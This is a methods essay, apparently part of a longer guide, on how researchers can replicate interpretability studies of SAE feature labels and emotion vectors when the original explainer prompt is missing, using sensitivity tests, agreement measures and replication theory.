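The main analysis still uses the frozen prompt, and the alternatives are the remaining candidates from the reconstruction. They should differ on the points the replicator is unsure about, such as whether the explainer saw inactive passages. Eight rewordings of one request would test only the effect of wording, but the original prompt may have contained a different request.

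Only the prompt should change between runs. The subject model, the features, the model versions, the decoding settings and everything else stay fixed. This rule is easy to break by accident because many pipelines draw new passages at random on every run. Some candidate prompts need different passages for the explainer, but the scorer should test all the descriptions on the same saved set of passages. If the scorer's prompt is also missing, the replicator can vary the explainer's prompt first, save the descriptions, and then score them with different scorer prompts.

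One of the two controls this test needs is to rerun the frozen prompt unchanged, which shows how much results usually differ between runs. A spread across prompts is evidence that the prompt matters only if it is larger than that difference.

The other control is to shuffle the descriptions, so that the scorer tests each feature with a description of a different one. Chen's results on public fuzzing items show why this is necessary. The items came from past runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features. (The site had not stored the marks on the tokens, so Chen rebuilt them from its code.) A simple rule that checked only whether the middle token was marked had an average accuracy of 0.979 on 500 features, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers. When the layout reveals the answer like this, scores may hardly depend on the descriptions, so they could stay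 the same under every explainer prompt. Chen found little sign that the language-model scorers had used this shortcut, but only 16 items per scorer could have shown whether they did.

Chen then cut passages at random points, which removed the clue. One scorer's simulation score averaged 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Because the score depends so strongly on the description, agreement between explainer prompts is informative.

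The number of prompts also matters. Suppose the original prompt is no more unusual than the replicator's $m$ candidates. The original's score is then as likely as any of the others to be the highest or the lowest, so the chance that it falls outside the candidates' range is

$$\frac{2}{m+1}.$$

If the original prompt is like another random draw from the same pool as the candidate prompts, the chance that its result falls outside the range of the candidates' results is 50% with three candidates and 20% with nine. The real risk is probably higher, because one person's candidates tend to share that person's assumptions.

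### Two measures of agreement

Comparing only the average score under each prompt can hide large changes in individual scores. In this invented example, a replicator scores six features under three prompts.

| Feature | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Feature's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
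| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Average** | **0.65** | **0.65** | **0.65** | **0.65** |

All three prompts have the same average, but the two best features are 1 and 2 under prompt A, 3 and 4 under prompt B, and 2 and 3 under prompt C.

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

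$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's scores across prompts, and $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score under every prompt.

To estimate the variance within features, take each score's distance from its feature's average, square it, and add up the results. The total is 0.16. Dividing by 12 (18 scores minus 6 averages) gives $\sigma^2_{\text{within}} = 0.0133$. The six averages have a variance of 0.027. Part of that is noise, because each average comes from only three scores, so

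$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = 0.027 - \frac{0.0133}{3} = 0.0226, \qquad \text{ICC} = \frac{0.0226}{0.0226 + 0.0133} = 0.63.$$

This is the simplest version of the ICC. Another version, for cases where every feature gets the same prompts, gives 0.62. When scores vary a lot within features, the subtraction can produce a negative estimate, which in practice means the ICC is about zero.

*Top-k overlap* compares the $k$ best features under two prompts. If these are the sets $T_A$ and $T_B$, the overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

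$$J_k = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{|T_A \cup T_B|}.$$

For $k = 2$, prompts A and B have no top feature in common, so their overlap is 0. The other two pairs of prompts share one feature out of three, which gives 1/3 each and an average of 0.22. Picking features at random from a pool of $N$ would give roughly $k/(2N-k)$, which is 0.20 here. The *lift* is the ratio of the two, 1.1, so the top two features agree about as well as random picks would. (The exact chance value for a pool this small is 0.24, which puts the lift slightly below 1.)

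Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating scores as unreliable if the ICC is below 0.5 or the lift is below 2. The invented example meets the ICC threshold but not the lift threshold, because the same features score poorly across prompts while the best-scoring features vary. The lift matters more than the ICC to a replicator who wants to pick features for further study.

The ICC falls if one prompt raises every score by the same amount, even though the order of the features doesn't change. It also depends on the features in the sample. If they are all about equally easy to describe, $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is small, and even small differences in scores between prompts produce a low ICC.

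### Which parts of a pipeline move the scores

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues applied both measures to SAE features from two subject models, the very small Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual Apertus-8B. Each experiment aimed for about 250 features.

They used four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and *purity*. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced purity in *FADE*. A language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the description, and purity is high if the feature is most active on the passages that express it.

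The team changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

- the text collection (general web text from two sources, Wikipedia, or computer code),
- the random draw of passages, with five draws of ten from the 100 most active,
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini), and
- the wording of the finished description, with the original and three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. The table gives the ICC for Pythia, then Apertus. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and one below 0.5 is poor.

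| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description barely affected simulation and detection. For Pythia, the reported lifts imply that two wordings typically shared nine of their top ten features for detection and seven for simulation, but only three for fuzzing.

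Drawing new passages changed the results far more. For simulation, most pairs of draws shared no top-ten features. A low ICC across text collections is easier to explain, because a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. That explanation fits less well for the two collections of web text, which also gave different results from each other.

Some of these figures may overstate the problem. The paper emphasises that average scores stay stable while individual features' scores change, but Pythia's average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. The ICC counts such shifts in the average as disagreement. They can't explain the low lift, though, because a uniform shift doesn't change the order of the features.

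The simulation prompt in the appendix also asks for one number per passage, but the paper describes a prediction for every token. If the team ran the prompt as printed, each correlation came from very few numbers, which alone would have made it noisy. Readers can spot this mismatch only because the paper includes its prompts.

The fuzzing results have a different weakness, which is that average scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. If the test barely separated good descriptions from bad ones, there was little stable difference between features for the ICC to measure. Fuzzing may be sensitive to wording in general, or this version may not have worked well.

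### What rewording descriptions leaves out

The study reworded the finished descriptions, not the prompts that produced them, so it gives only indirect evidence about the effect of missing prompts. Paraphrasing is supposed to keep a description's meaning, but a different explainer prompt can change the meaning as well as the wording, for example by leading the explainer to mention weaker cases. The figures in the last row of the table are therefore probably close to a best case for a replicator whose explainer prompt differs from the original.

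Even that best case depends partly on which model wrote the paraphrases. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored them, so it may have produced wordings that it processes in the same way. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICCs for Pythia stayed close to the earlier values for simulation (0.80) and detection (0.87), but the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

Changing the explainer gives a rough idea of what happens when the content of the descriptions can change as well. Given the same prompt and passages, the two explainers wrote different descriptions, and the ICC for simulation dropped to about 0.5. A new prompt for the same explainer might have a smaller or larger effect.

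One small experiment in the study changed the explainer prompt. The default prompt limits explanations to one or two sentences, and the alternative limits them to ten words. The shorter limit lowered simulation and detection scores for Apertus but made little difference for Pythia. This result is useful to replicators, who often have to guess a length limit, but the paper reports only average scores for the comparison.

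Van der Ben and colleagues also propose a checklist of what papers should report: the text collection, how the passages were sampled, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. The checklist omits the prompt, so a paper could include every item and a replicator would still have to guess the wording. Their stability test would work just as well if researchers varied the prompt instead.

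### Similar descriptions with different scores

Comparing new labels with published ones is a limited check on a reconstructed prompt, because identical labels can receive very different scores. In the same study, Gemini Flash described feature 2208 of Pythia in nearly the same words across five draws of passages. Three of the printed descriptions are identical ("Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions"), but their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01.

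The description can't explain those differences, so they must come from the passages or from noise in the scoring. Across the study, descriptions stayed similar even under the changes that made the scores least reliable. A replication could therefore produce descriptions that match the published ones in content and still get very different scores. A match in format alone is even weaker evidence that the scores will agree.

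Descriptions can also change while the simulation scores stay fairly similar. For feature 63699 of Apertus, the explainer's description was about headings with one text collection, physical properties with another, attributed statements with a third, and assembly code with the fourth. The scores stayed between 0.68 and 0.82. All four descriptions are unlikely to be right, and shuffled descriptions would be a useful control in cases like this.

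### Tests that changed the prompt itself

*FADE* is closer to the replicator's problem because Puri and colleagues changed the explainer's prompt directly. They scored descriptions of 1,000 randomly chosen features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

Besides purity, they measured *clarity* and *responsiveness*. For clarity, a language model writes new texts that fit the description, and the test is whether the feature is more active on them than on ordinary text. If $a_c$ is the activation on a text that fits and $a_n$ the activation on an ordinary one, the score is

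$$\left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|,$$

which is 0 if the feature can't tell the two apart and 1 if it always can. Responsiveness uses the same formula, but with existing passages that a language model has rated as fitting or not fitting the description.

The table shows how the average scores for SAE features changed. The last two rows, included for comparison, show the effect of changing something other than the instructions.

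| Change | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no worked examples to 20 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| From marked tokens to a list of activation values | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.72 |
| From 5 passages to 50 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| From Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-4o as explainer | 0.54 → 0.61 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.70 → 0.73 |

Adding worked examples helped about as much as switching to a stronger explainer, though none of the changes made a dramatic difference. Papers usually name the explainer but often leave the worked examples out of their prompt descriptions. Most of the gain came from the first five examples, so a replicator who knows that the original prompt had several, but not which ones, can at least match the number.

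The small gain in the comparison between marked tokens and listed values may not come from the format, because the two printed prompts also differ in their instructions and worked examples. Puri and colleagues say the result contradicts earlier work, so the better format may depend on the explainer or the test.

Like the length-limit experiment, *FADE* reports averages and distributions over features, but not whether the same features scored well under each prompt, so nobody can calculate an ICC or a top-k overlap from the published tables. A replicator could collect the missing data cheaply. In 2025, describing 1,000 features cost about \$2 to \$5, depending on the number of worked examples, so using eight prompts would have cost between \$17 and \$41 before scoring.

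*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) also tested the effect of changing a prompt directly, but on a related problem. It asked language models to rank the inputs that had influenced their decisions, such as facts about a client who needed a financial adviser. One prompt let the models name the inputs in their own words, and an otherwise matching prompt made them choose from a fixed list. The study scored how often the input at a given rank changed. The fixed list reduced this score from 0.929 to 0.235 in the adviser task and from 0.858 to 0.240 in a second task.

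Part of that drop occurs because "income" and "annual earnings" count as different answers when the wording is free. But a replicator who didn't know about the list would have had the same problem and might have concluded that the method was unstable. The study concerns models' accounts of their own decisions, not internal features, so its numbers don't apply to feature labels.

Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026) tested the effect of wording alone in *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*. Their method turns a scientific paper into a small set of changes to a language model's weights, so that the model answers questions as if it had read the paper. Averaging these changes over a group of physics papers gives a model that can name the group's field. This is similar to labelling a feature, because both use a prompt to get words for something that exists only as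 numbers.

The team wrote eight prompts that each asked for a field name of two or three words, and ran them on 30 groups of papers with all other settings fixed. On average, the eight prompts produced 3.2 distinct labels per group. The most common label made up 72% of the answers, and a pair of prompts gave exactly the same label 51% of the time. When the prompts asked for a description of two or three sentences instead, no two answers were identical.

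The meaning changed much less than the wording. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, two labels for the same group averaged 0.787, compared with 0.463 for labels of different groups. For the longer descriptions, the figures were 0.705 and 0.244. Mansuri and colleagues conclude that rephrasing the prompt rarely changes the content, which seems fair.

This result helps a replicator who knows the question in the original prompt but not its exact wording. It is less helpful when the question is also unknown, because all eight prompts used the same one. The test also compared the labels only with each other, without scoring them against activations. Those scores can differ even for identical descriptions, as they did for feature 2208.

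### Changing many choices at once

Papers that omit the stimulus prompt tend to omit other details too, such as the number of texts or the token at which the team recorded activations. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) changed eight such choices together. The study tested the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and each model wrote its own emotional texts.

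| Choice | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Five templates | One prompt |
| Texts per prompt | Ten | One |
| Decoding | Always the most probable token | Random sampling |
| Maximum length | 256 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Where to record activations | Midway through the generated text | The last token |
| Layer | The middle layer | The layer that best separates the emotions |
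| Chat formatting | On | Off |
| Subtracted baseline | Neutral texts | The average over all emotions |

For each setting, Jeong calculated how similar every pair of emotion vectors was, then compared the two sets of similarities with a rank correlation. If both settings had produced the same pattern, with "afraid" close to "nervous" and far from "calm", the correlation would have been near 1. It was 0.019 for Mistral and 0.033 for Llama, so the two sets of similarities were almost unrelated.

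For comparison, Jeong applied a single method to five families of models, having them read existing passages instead of writing their own, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between families. Different models measured with the same method therefore agreed far more closely than the two methods did on a single model.

Jeong did not test the eight choices separately, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the prompts. The number of prompts could account for most of it or none of it. The second setting apparently used only one text for each emotion, which would make the vectors noisy. Running that setting twice might have shown that its results vary between runs, but the paper reports no repeat run. The paper also describes the second setting's numerical precision inconsistently, as reduced in one place and as the same higher precision as the first setting in another.

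The result is still a useful warning, because both settings fit the phrase "emotion vectors from generated texts", and a reader with only that phrase could easily choose the other one. When several details are missing, the sensitivity test should therefore vary them as well as the prompt, first one at a time and then in a few combinations.

### Deciding which conclusions survive

A study can support several conclusions, and a change of prompt may affect only some of them, so saying that "the results depend on the prompt" is too vague to be useful. It is better to list the conclusions before running the test and check each one under every prompt. In the invented example with six features, two conclusions hold under all three prompts: the average score is 0.65, and features 2 and 3 score higher than features 5 and 6. The conclusion that feature 1 is the best holds only under prompt A.

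Many papers conclude that one method is better than another. If $\bar{x}_j$ and $\bar{y}_j$ are the average scores of the two methods under prompt $j$, the relevant numbers are the differences

$$\Delta_j = \bar{x}_j - \bar{y}_j.$$

The conclusion holds if every $\Delta_j$ has the same sign and the smallest is larger than the usual difference between two runs of the same prompt. The averages can change a lot without affecting this. For example, the ConSim formats mostly changed the level of the scores and had much less effect on the order of the methods.

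*FADE* has a good example with real features. Puri and colleagues compared two SAEs, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000. They scored their own descriptions and Neuronpedia's, which came from a similar pipeline with different prompts and data preparation.

| Clarity | Smaller SAE | Larger SAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own descriptions | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Neuronpedia's descriptions | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

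The smaller SAE scores higher with both sets of descriptions, and it also does better on responsiveness, purity and a fourth measure, so its advantage holds whichever descriptions are used. The scores themselves change, however. With the team's descriptions, even the larger SAE scores 0.46, slightly above the smaller SAE with Neuronpedia's. Comparing only those two scores would suggest that larger SAEs are easier to describe. The prompts may not be the main reason for the gap between the pipelines, since the pipelines also differed in other ways. The team had also used *FADE* to improve its own prompt.

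The Doc2LoRA study also has a conclusion that holds when the prompt is reworded. Mansuri and colleagues blended pairs of papers in different proportions, asked for an abstract of the result, and measured how closely the abstract followed the requested mix. A perfect match would give a slope of 1. Across four wordings of the prompt, the slope stayed between 1.11 and 1.20 for their method and between 0.29 and 0.41 for a model that had both papers in its prompt. The ranges are so far apart that another rewording is unlikely to close the gap.

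Conclusions about particular features need stricter checks. For example, a stable average over thousands of features does not support the claim that feature 4,012 represents deception. To test that claim, the replicator should compare that feature's labels from every prompt, with the same blind grading used to check the reconstruction. For a claim about the "ten most interpretable features", the replicator should compute the top-k overlap for $k = 10$.

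If a conclusion fails under some prompts, the next step is to change one choice in the prompt at a time to find out which is responsible. This also makes it easier to follow up with the authors, because someone who no longer has the explainer's prompt may still remember whether it included any inactive passages.

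## Interpreting agreement and disagreement with the original

The sensitivity test gives the replicator some idea of how much the result depends on the prompt. What the result means for the original paper depends on which claim is being tested. Suppose a paper reports an average detection score of 0.74 for its feature labels and concludes that the features are interpretable. A replicator could be asking whether 0.74 is correct, whether the labelling procedure works as described, whether the features really are interpretable, or whether the same is true of other models. A run with a reconstructed prompt provides much better evidence on some of these questions than on others.

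### Four claims and what each outcome shows

| Claim | If the reproduction agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| The reported numbers are right | Weak support, since a different prompt can give the same number by luck | Very little, since a different prompt can easily give a different number |
| The original procedure works as described | The description was enough to get the result, though perhaps by another route | The description omits something important, or the procedure doesn't work |
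| The phenomenon is real | Often good support, because the result survived a change of wording | Some evidence against it, but less than with the original prompt |
| The phenomenon extends to other models | Good support, if the replicator used another model | Some evidence against it, unless the prompt or another change is to blame |

Checking the numbers properly requires the original materials, but not always the prompt. For example, if a paper released a score for every feature, anyone can recalculate the average.

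The second claim is partly about the quality of the description. In *Making Replication Mainstream*, Zwaan, Etz and colleagues quote the psychologist Knight Dunlap, who wrote in 1926 that proof begins only when another person can repeat the experiment from the description alone. By that standard, an outsider with a reconstructed prompt is testing the description fairly, and a failure suggests that the description may be missing something important. The original team can't easily run this test because, as Dunlap pointed out, experimenters who repeat their own work may repeat what they did the first time instead of following what they wrote down.

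The last two claims are easy to confuse, because repeating work on a closed model usually requires switching to a different model. When Hollowell found that emotion vectors in Gemma tracked human ratings of pleasantness, the result supported both the claim that the phenomenon is real and the claim that it extends to a second model. A failure would have been harder to interpret, since the pattern might exist in Claude but not in Gemma.

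### Why agreement under a different prompt can count for more

An exact rerun reproduces the original's mistakes along with its findings. Suppose a paper reports that a model has many features for emotions, but all the worked examples in its explainer prompt were about emotions, which led the explainer to label too many features that way. Anyone who reran that prompt would get the same excess, but a replicator who wrote a new prompt with other examples probably would not.

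What matters is how much more likely agreement is if the phenomenon is real than if it is an artefact of the prompt:

$$\frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{artefact})}.$$

With the original prompt, agreement is likely whether the finding is real or an artefact, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. With a different prompt, the probability of agreement might be 0.7 if the finding is real and 0.1 if it is an artefact (invented figures), which gives a ratio of 7. The ratio rises because a different prompt is less likely than the original to reproduce a real finding, but much less likely to reproduce an artefact.

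Agreement with the original conclusion is only weak evidence that the original procedure was sound. The original team could have reached a true conclusion with a badly flawed prompt, and a replicator using a better prompt would then confirm the conclusion without discovering the flaw.

Results from two explainer prompts can also agree because they share a flaw. If the layout of a test gives away the answer, as in Chen's fuzzing items, agreement between the prompts is weak evidence for the original finding. A new prompt removes only artefacts of the old wording, so the replicator still has to rule out those from the texts, the scorer or the layout of the test.

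### Where a disagreement can come from

Earp and Trafimow imagine a researcher who follows a published method as closely as possible and gets a different result. She or the original laboratory may have made a mistake, such as writing down the wrong number. The effect may also be real but appear only under conditions nobody has identified, or producing it may take skills she hasn't yet learned. They conclude that a single replication can't settle the matter but can still be informative.

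When an interpretability reproduction disagrees with the original, the main possible causes are the reconstructed prompt, the subject model, the data, a coding error and a false original claim. A false original claim is plausible, given replication results in other fields. Nosek and Errington count 190 claims that six large projects in the social and behavioural sciences tried to replicate. By each project's main criterion, 90 of them (47%) replicated. Nobody has a comparable figure for interpretability.

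A missing prompt weakens the evidence from a failure, and a short calculation with invented probabilities shows by how much. Let $H$ be the claim that the phenomenon is real, and suppose that a reader gives it a 60% chance before the reproduction. The replicator uses the original model and data. With the original prompt, the reproduction fails ($F$) 10% of the time if $H$ is true and 90% of the time if it is false. By Bayes' rule, belief in $H$ after a failure is

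$$P(H \mid F) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.14.$$

Now suppose that the prompt is unpublished and the reconstruction has a 50% chance of being adequate, meaning close enough to the original to show the phenomenon if it exists. An adequate prompt fails as often as the original would. An inadequate one fails 80% of the time even if $H$ is true. The overall chance of failure if $H$ is true is then

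$$P(F \mid H) = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.45,$$

and belief in $H$ falls only to

$$P(H \mid F) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.45}{0.6 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.43.$$

| Prompt | Belief before | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 14% | 93% |
| Reconstructed, 90% likely to be adequate | 60% | 22% | 93% |
| Reconstructed, 50% likely to be adequate | 60% | 43% | 89% |
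| Reconstructed, 10% likely to be adequate | 60% | 55% | 80% |

Doubt about the prompt weakens a failure as evidence much more than it weakens a success, because a poor prompt easily explains a failure but doesn't explain a success nearly as well. The figures for success assume that a false claim produces a match only 10% of the time. That rate is reasonable if the replicator froze the prompt in advance, but far too low if they adjusted it until the results matched.

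A failure also lowers the chance that the reconstructed prompt was adequate, to 33% in the 50% case. If the earlier checks, held-out outputs and a sensitivity test, raise that chance to 90% beforehand (second row), a failure is almost as informative as it would be with the original prompt.

### Hong's reversed sign

Hong attributes the reversed sign of the steering correlation to the subject model, Llama 3.1 8B, but several details of the experiment were also missing. This is only a partial example of a missing prompt, because Hong had the original preference question.

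The explanation is that when Hong steered with a positive emotion such as "grateful", helpful and engaging activities gained points as expected, but aversive, misaligned and unsafe ones lost so many that the average fell. The main evidence is Hong's smaller pilot, which used the same model and code but only four categories of activity. Steering with "grateful" raised the average by 0.5 points in the pilot but lowered it by 4.5 with eight categories. The correlation in the pilot was +0.868. The emotion vectors hardly differed between the two runs, with a similarity of 95%.

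This is good evidence that the choice of activities affects the sign of the correlation, but weaker evidence of a difference between models, because Llama produced both signs. One of the four categories was negative in the pilot, compared with three of the eight in the full run. To show a difference between models, Hong relies on the Claude run, where the correlation was positive for all eight categories. But that run used the original steering layers, token positions and division of activities, all of which Hong had to choose for Llama. The two runs therefore differ in these details as well as in the model.

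Of those details, the division into steered and control activities is more suspect than the constant in the Elo formula. The constant mostly affects the size of the changes, but the division could affect their direction, because in the usual form of Elo every point one activity gains is lost by another. If the steered half drops by 4.5 points on average, the control half rises by 4.5, so the result depends on which activities are in each half. Hong balanced the categories but tried only one division.

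Hong also argues that the reversal is not a bug, since the same code gave the expected sign in the pilot. But code that works in a pilot can fail when the study grows, as one of Hong's own corrections shows. The outdated list of positive and negative emotions was left over from the pilot and covered only its smaller set of emotions. In the full run it produced a score of 0 out of 3, which became 3 out of 3 after Hong corrected the list. That error can't explain the reversed correlation, which doesn't use the list, but a similar one could.

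The missing-space error is an even better warning because it looked like a finding about the model. Before the correction, the number of emotion vectors that seemed to promote their own emotion word was well below the 20 that Hong required. A replicator who stopped there might have reported that emotion vectors in Llama are largely unrelated to emotion words. Of the three criteria known to have failed at some point in the full run, two failed because of the code. The third may well have failed for a different reason, but a coding error deserves more attention as a possible cause than Hong gives it.

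| Explanation for the reversed sign | Evidence so far | A useful next check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama responds differently from Claude | Claude had a positive correlation with all eight categories | Run the same code on other open-weight models |
| The choice of activities | The sign changed when the list grew | Repeat the full run with only the pilot's four categories |
| The missing steering details | Hong had to choose the layer, the token positions and the division | Steer at several layers and divide the activities in several ways |
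| A coding error | Two other criteria failed because of the code | Use the same code to steer story writing, where "happy" should give happier stories |
| A false original claim | None directly | Rerun the original experiment, which takes access to Claude's activations |

Another reason for caution is that Hong chose Llama partly because it was the only model in the pilot whose preferences moved in the expected direction under both positive and negative emotions. The best of several models often owes part of its lead to luck, so the positive sign in the pilot may never have been stable.

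The reversal is evidence against extending the claim to Llama, at least with these activities and settings, but it has almost no bearing on whether +0.85 is correct for Claude. The size of the correlation suggests that the vectors systematically influence Llama's preferences, but the changes were so small that this also needs to be checked with a repeat run.

### Features that may not carry over between models

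Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt faced a similar problem in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, published in January 2026. They tested two of Anthropic's central claims, that SAE features are interpretable and that researchers can use them to steer a model. Anthropic had made both claims about Claude 3 Sonnet, which outsiders can't inspect, so the team used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of 32 SAEs, one per layer, each with about 32,000 features. The feature labels came from Neuronpedia, where OpenAI's o4-mini had generated them.

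The team reproduced the basic results. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences, from unrelated to clearly about coffee. When the team strengthened the feature, Llama completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Weakening it removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. More abstract features, such as ones for regret and for hypothetical statements, also behaved as their labels suggested.

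Other labels were unreliable. The feature that the paper's title refers to was labeled "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the team suppressed it and asked Llama to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Layer 18 had five coffee features with different labels, so the team wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label and measured how active each feature was on all five lists. The feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of them.

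The effect of steering depended on the layer and the strength. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic text in early ones and had little effect in late ones. With a feature for tennis, Llama named soccer as its favourite sport at strength 1 and tennis only at strength 2. A feature about coffee and health led to coffee at strength 5 and tea at 6, and the grammar began to break down at 8. This sensitivity matters for Hong's result because Hong steered at only one layer and one strength.

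One feature's label referred to exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but the feature was also active on photographic exposure. Ronge and colleagues suggest that the feature might combine several human concepts, the explainer might have described it badly, or the steering might have failed. The explainer is a likely cause of the poor labels in general, because Neuronpedia used a different model and pipeline from Anthropic's. With a better prompt, o4-mini might have identified the first letters that "coffee" and "coffin" share. Steering doesn't use the label, so a bad explainer prompt can't have caused its sensitivity to layer and strength, although the label does determine what the researcher expects to see.

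To apply their results to Claude, the team had to assume that different models learn similar features, an idea known as *universality*. They assume only the weak version, which holds that models with similar tasks, data and architectures tend to learn similar features. The strong version holds that all models converge on the same basic units of computation.

The team's failures depend on this assumption more than its successes do. Finding a multilingual coffee feature in Llama is some evidence that such features are common across models. A bad label in Llama counts against Anthropic's results only if Claude's features and labels have similar problems, and the SAEs differed greatly in size (Anthropic's largest had about 34 million features). The examples don't show how common either outcome is, because the team picked them by hand and chose the coffee feature partly for its normal behaviour.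 The team argues that a method meant for safety-critical use shouldn't have failures that are so easy to find. That is a fair criticism of the method's general reliability, but it doesn't show that the original demonstrations were wrong.

### Does a run with a new prompt count as a replication?

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what makes a study a replication, and the definition matters in practice to a researcher using a reconstructed prompt. Nosek and Errington call a study a replication only if the researcher would let either outcome change their confidence in the original claim. If a conflicting result would not make the researcher less confident in the claim, the study only tests how far the claim generalises.

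A run with a reconstructed prompt can be a replication or a test of generality, depending on how likely the prompt is to be adequate. In the invented example, a failure lowered belief from 60% to 43% when the prompt had an even chance of being adequate, so that run was a replication. With a 10% chance, belief barely moved, and the run would be closer to a test of generality. Nosek and Errington don't require success and failure to have equal weight, but they warn against deciding whether a study was a replication after the result is known, because people can then accept the successes and dismiss the failures as different experiments. A replicator can avoid this by stating the chance that the prompt is adequate before the final run.

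In *What Is a Replication?*, Machery (2020) bases a different account of replication on the statistical distinction between *random* factors, which stand for a wider population, and *fixed* factors, which are of interest in themselves. In a psychology experiment, the participants are usually a random factor, because the researcher wants to draw conclusions about people in general. According to Machery, a replication draws a new sample of the factors that the original treated as random, and its purpose is only to find out whether the original experiment was reliable. He considers the idea of conceptual replication confused and thinks the dispute over whether direct or conceptual replications are better should be dropped.

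Whether a run with a new prompt counts as a replication depends on what the original paper claims. If the paper claims that a model's features are interpretable, without mentioning any particular wording, its prompt is in effect one of many that could have been used. A run with another suitable prompt is then a replication, and the original team can't dismiss a failure merely because the wording differed. If the paper claims only that one specific prompt produces good labels, nobody can replicate the result without that prompt.

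Other philosophers have objected to Machery's account. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, argues that there are good reasons to distinguish direct from conceptual replication and that the new account changes the terms misleadingly. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, say it describes the function and types of replication much as existing accounts do. They also think it is too restrictive about what researchers can generalise from a replication, which they attribute to a misunderstanding of how random sampling relates to generality. They think the account leaves out a deeper disagreement about values and how science should use its resources.

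The objection about sampling matters in practice because replicators don't draw prompts at random from all suitable prompts. They write a few that seem plausible to them, and these tend to resemble one another. If eight such prompts give the same result, the case for expecting it from a ninth rests mainly on reasons to think the differences between prompts don't matter, for example that the eight varied the passages, the question and the worked examples.

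### Tacit knowledge and the experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins has studied why scientists often struggle to repeat each other's work even with a written description. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows the measurement of a sapphire crystal's quality factor, Q, which is higher the longer the crystal rings after someone sets it vibrating. For about 20 years, a team in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million, which laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland had failed to get near.

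A group in Glasgow finally measured a value above 100 million in June 1999, after a Moscow scientist had worked in its laboratory. He hung the crystal on very fine silk thread, which he sometimes greased by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Moscow team had reported that a film of fat was important, but no description could convey the right amount. The Glasgow group also learned from him how patient they had to be, because a value that stayed the same all morning might still be too low.

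Collins divides such *tacit knowledge* into five kinds. An unpublished prompt belongs to the easiest to understand, *concealed knowledge*, which authors leave out for lack of space or because they don't want to share it. A prompt is already text, unlike the feel of a greased thread, so the authors can publish all of it. Two other kinds are harder to pass on. In *mismatched salience*, the authors don't realise that a detail needs explaining, and the outsider doesn't know to ask. An opening bracket at the start of the model's reply is a likely example. *Unrecognised knowledge* consists of habits whose importance neither side has noticed, such as always putting passages in the same order. Publishing the prompt and the code would reveal many of these details, but perhaps not why they matter.

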